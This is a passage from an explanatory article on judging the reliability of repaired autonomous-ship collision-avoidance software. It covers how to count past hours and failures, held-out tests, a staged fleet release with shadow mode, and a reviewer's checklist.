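Replaying old logs extends this to real traffic. If the new version gives the same commands throughout a recorded clean encounter, the encounter would have been clean with the new version too. If the commands differ, engineers can't tell from the recording how the encounter would have ended. The ship keeps raw sensor data for only 30 days, or about 490 hours of sailing. For the other 1,310 hours it has only the decision log, which starts from finished tracks, so engineers can use it to test a new route planner but not a new radar filter.

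With Bayesian discounting, the assessor counts each old hour as a fraction of a new one, according to how similar the versions seem. Suppose the fraction is one half and the repaired ship now sails 1,000 hours without a failure:

| Approach | Hours counted | Failures counted | Upper bound per hour | Upper bound per year | Chance of another 1,000 clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the count | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0030 | 18 | 50 percent |
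| Carry over the replayed hours only | 1,490 | 1 | 0.0032 | 19 | 36 percent |
| Count old hours at half weight | 1,900 | 1 | 0.0025 | 15 | 43 percent |
| Carry over everything | 2,800 | 1 | 0.0017 | 10 | 54 percent |
| Carry over the hours but delete the failure | 2,800 | 0 | 0.0011 | 6 | 74 percent |

The developers have removed the fault, but the last row applies only if their repair is perfect and has introduced no new faults. The filter update that caused the failure was itself a repair, meant to stop needless turns.

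Keeping the failure in the record can be stricter than restarting the test. An assessor who keeps it has to accept about 580 of the old hours before the bound falls below the one from a restart. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, found the same problem with the protection system of a nuclear reactor. To show with 99 percent confidence that it failed less than once in 1,000 demands, the system had to handle 4,602 in a row correctly. If it failed on demand 1,000, their calculation required 5,635 clean demands after the repair, because an early failure is evidence against the software and perhaps against the people who wrote it. If it failed on the last demand, 2,033 were enough. If testers restart the same test after every failure, even a poor system will eventually pass by luck.

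By the same reasoning, supporting the invented ship's claim of one failure in 10,000 encounters now takes about 47,400 encounters in total. The ship has had about 11,500, counting the simulated ones, so it needs roughly 36,000 more without a failure, compared with 30,000 for a system with no history. A hundred computers could simulate those 36,000 encounters in six hours. Littlewood and Wright's rule still assumes that the repair adds no serious new fault.

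Some assessors use their beliefs about the old version as a cautious starting point for the new one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that this is too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. For example, suppose an assessor thinks the old software is equally likely to fail once in 100 encounters or once in a million. If the same were true of the new software, 1,000 encounters without a failure would practically rule out the bad case. But if the repair improved the bad case to one failure in 1,000, software that bad would still get through 1,000 encounters without a failure 37 percent of the time, and there would be a 27 percent chance that the ship has it.

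Confidence that a change has done no harm also needs its own evidence. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a new component can meet its specification better than the old one and still make the whole system less reliable, as the stricter filter did. The calculation that Zhao and colleagues use for a new route also applies to a new version, and the testing required again falls steeply as the assessor becomes surer that nothing has got worse. Good regression tests can therefore save far more testing than they require, if they do justify the extra confidence.

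### Testing more than the failed scenario

The repaired software has to pass a new test based on the October encounter, but passing proves very little. If the developers merely lowered the camera's confidence threshold from 0.60 to 0.40, the ship would pass, but it would keep reacting to waves and still miss boats after dark.

The tests should cover the whole class of conditions in which a small boat returns a weak radar echo while the camera is impaired for any reason, such as salt, darkness, glare, fog or complete failure. They should vary the boat's size, speed and direction, as well as the waves and rain. The team also needs to test ordinary encounters with no small boat nearby, to count how often the ship turns needlessly.

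Suppose an independent assessor generates 600 encounters of this class, gives the developers 300 to work with and keeps the other 300 secret. If the repaired software passes all 300 secret cases, the upper bound on its failure rate within the class is 3/300, or 1 percent. In the fleet's logs, four of about 5,800 encounters belonged to the class. At that frequency, a 1 percent failure rate would add about seven failures per million encounters, well below the claimed limit of 100 per million. Even if the class were ten times as common as in the logs, it would add only about 70.

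The secret cases work only once. If the developers see a case the software failed, they can tune the next version to pass it, so the assessor needs a fresh set. The assessor also has to record failed attempts, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A system with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even with fresh cases each time.

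### Releasing the repair in stages

The owner can now put the new version into service gradually. Hake and colleagues list "shadow modes" and staged introduction among the established ways to assess automated vessels. In shadow mode, the new software receives live sensor data and calculates commands, but another version or an officer controls the ship. A plan for the invented fleet might be:

| Stage | In control | Length | Stop if |
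|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode on all twenty ships | Officers, or the software with the old filter | Three weeks, about 5,800 encounters | The new version misses a boat that the old filter or an officer finds in time |
| One ship | New version, with an officer keeping a full lookout | 1,000 hours, about 830 encounters | Any failure occurs |
| Whole fleet | New version | Three months, about 25,000 encounters | A ship misses a small boat in the same way again, or the fleet has six failures of any kind |

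Shadow mode costs little and can reveal boats the new version misses and needless turns it would make in real traffic. But the ship doesn't carry out the new version's turns, so shadow mode can't show how other vessels would respond to them. Three weeks would also include only about four encounters of the dangerous class, far too few to replace the 300 secret tests.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) pace such a release by its "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation for which the risk of a mishap stays below an agreed level. If the owner accepts a 10 percent risk of a failure and gives the old hours half weight, the horizon is 49 hours when the repaired AI first takes control, and twenty ships operating at once would use that up in about two and a half hours.

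After 1,000 clean hours, the horizon is only 103 hours, or about five hours for the fleet, so sea hours alone can't justify the last stage. If the assessor also accepts the 36,000 clean simulated encounters and all the earlier ones, the horizon grows to about 2,600 encounters, or nine days for twenty ships. How much weight the simulations should get therefore matters more than another month at sea.

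The stopping rule has to suit the size of the fleet. Stopping after any failure makes sense for one ship, because software that just meets its claimed failure rate has only about an 8 percent chance of failing in 830 encounters. On twenty ships, the same software would fail about ten times a year, so this rule would repeatedly stop a fleet that was performing as claimed. That fleet would average 2.5 failures every three months. Stopping at the sixth failure in three months would wrongly stop it about 4 percent of the time, and would stop a fleet with three times the permitted failure rate about 76 percent of the time.

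The owner should agree on these numbers with the flag state before the first stage, and name the person who can stop the release. By the time a fifth failure occurs, the owner will have twenty ships earning money and many reasons to dismiss the failure as a special case.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. Can the engineers reproduce the failure, and show which change prevents it?
2. Did the tests vary the conditions around the failure, using cases that the developers had never seen?
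3. Which safety margins shrank in the regression tests, even where the software still passed?
4. How many old hours did the assessor count, why that many, and is the failure still in the record?
5. Has the flag state surveyed the repair and checked whether the concept of operations and the risk assessment need to change?
6. Do any temporary limits or extra lookouts work in the conditions that caused the failure?
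7. Who can stop the release, at what number of failures, and how quickly can every ship return to a safe earlier version or to manual control?
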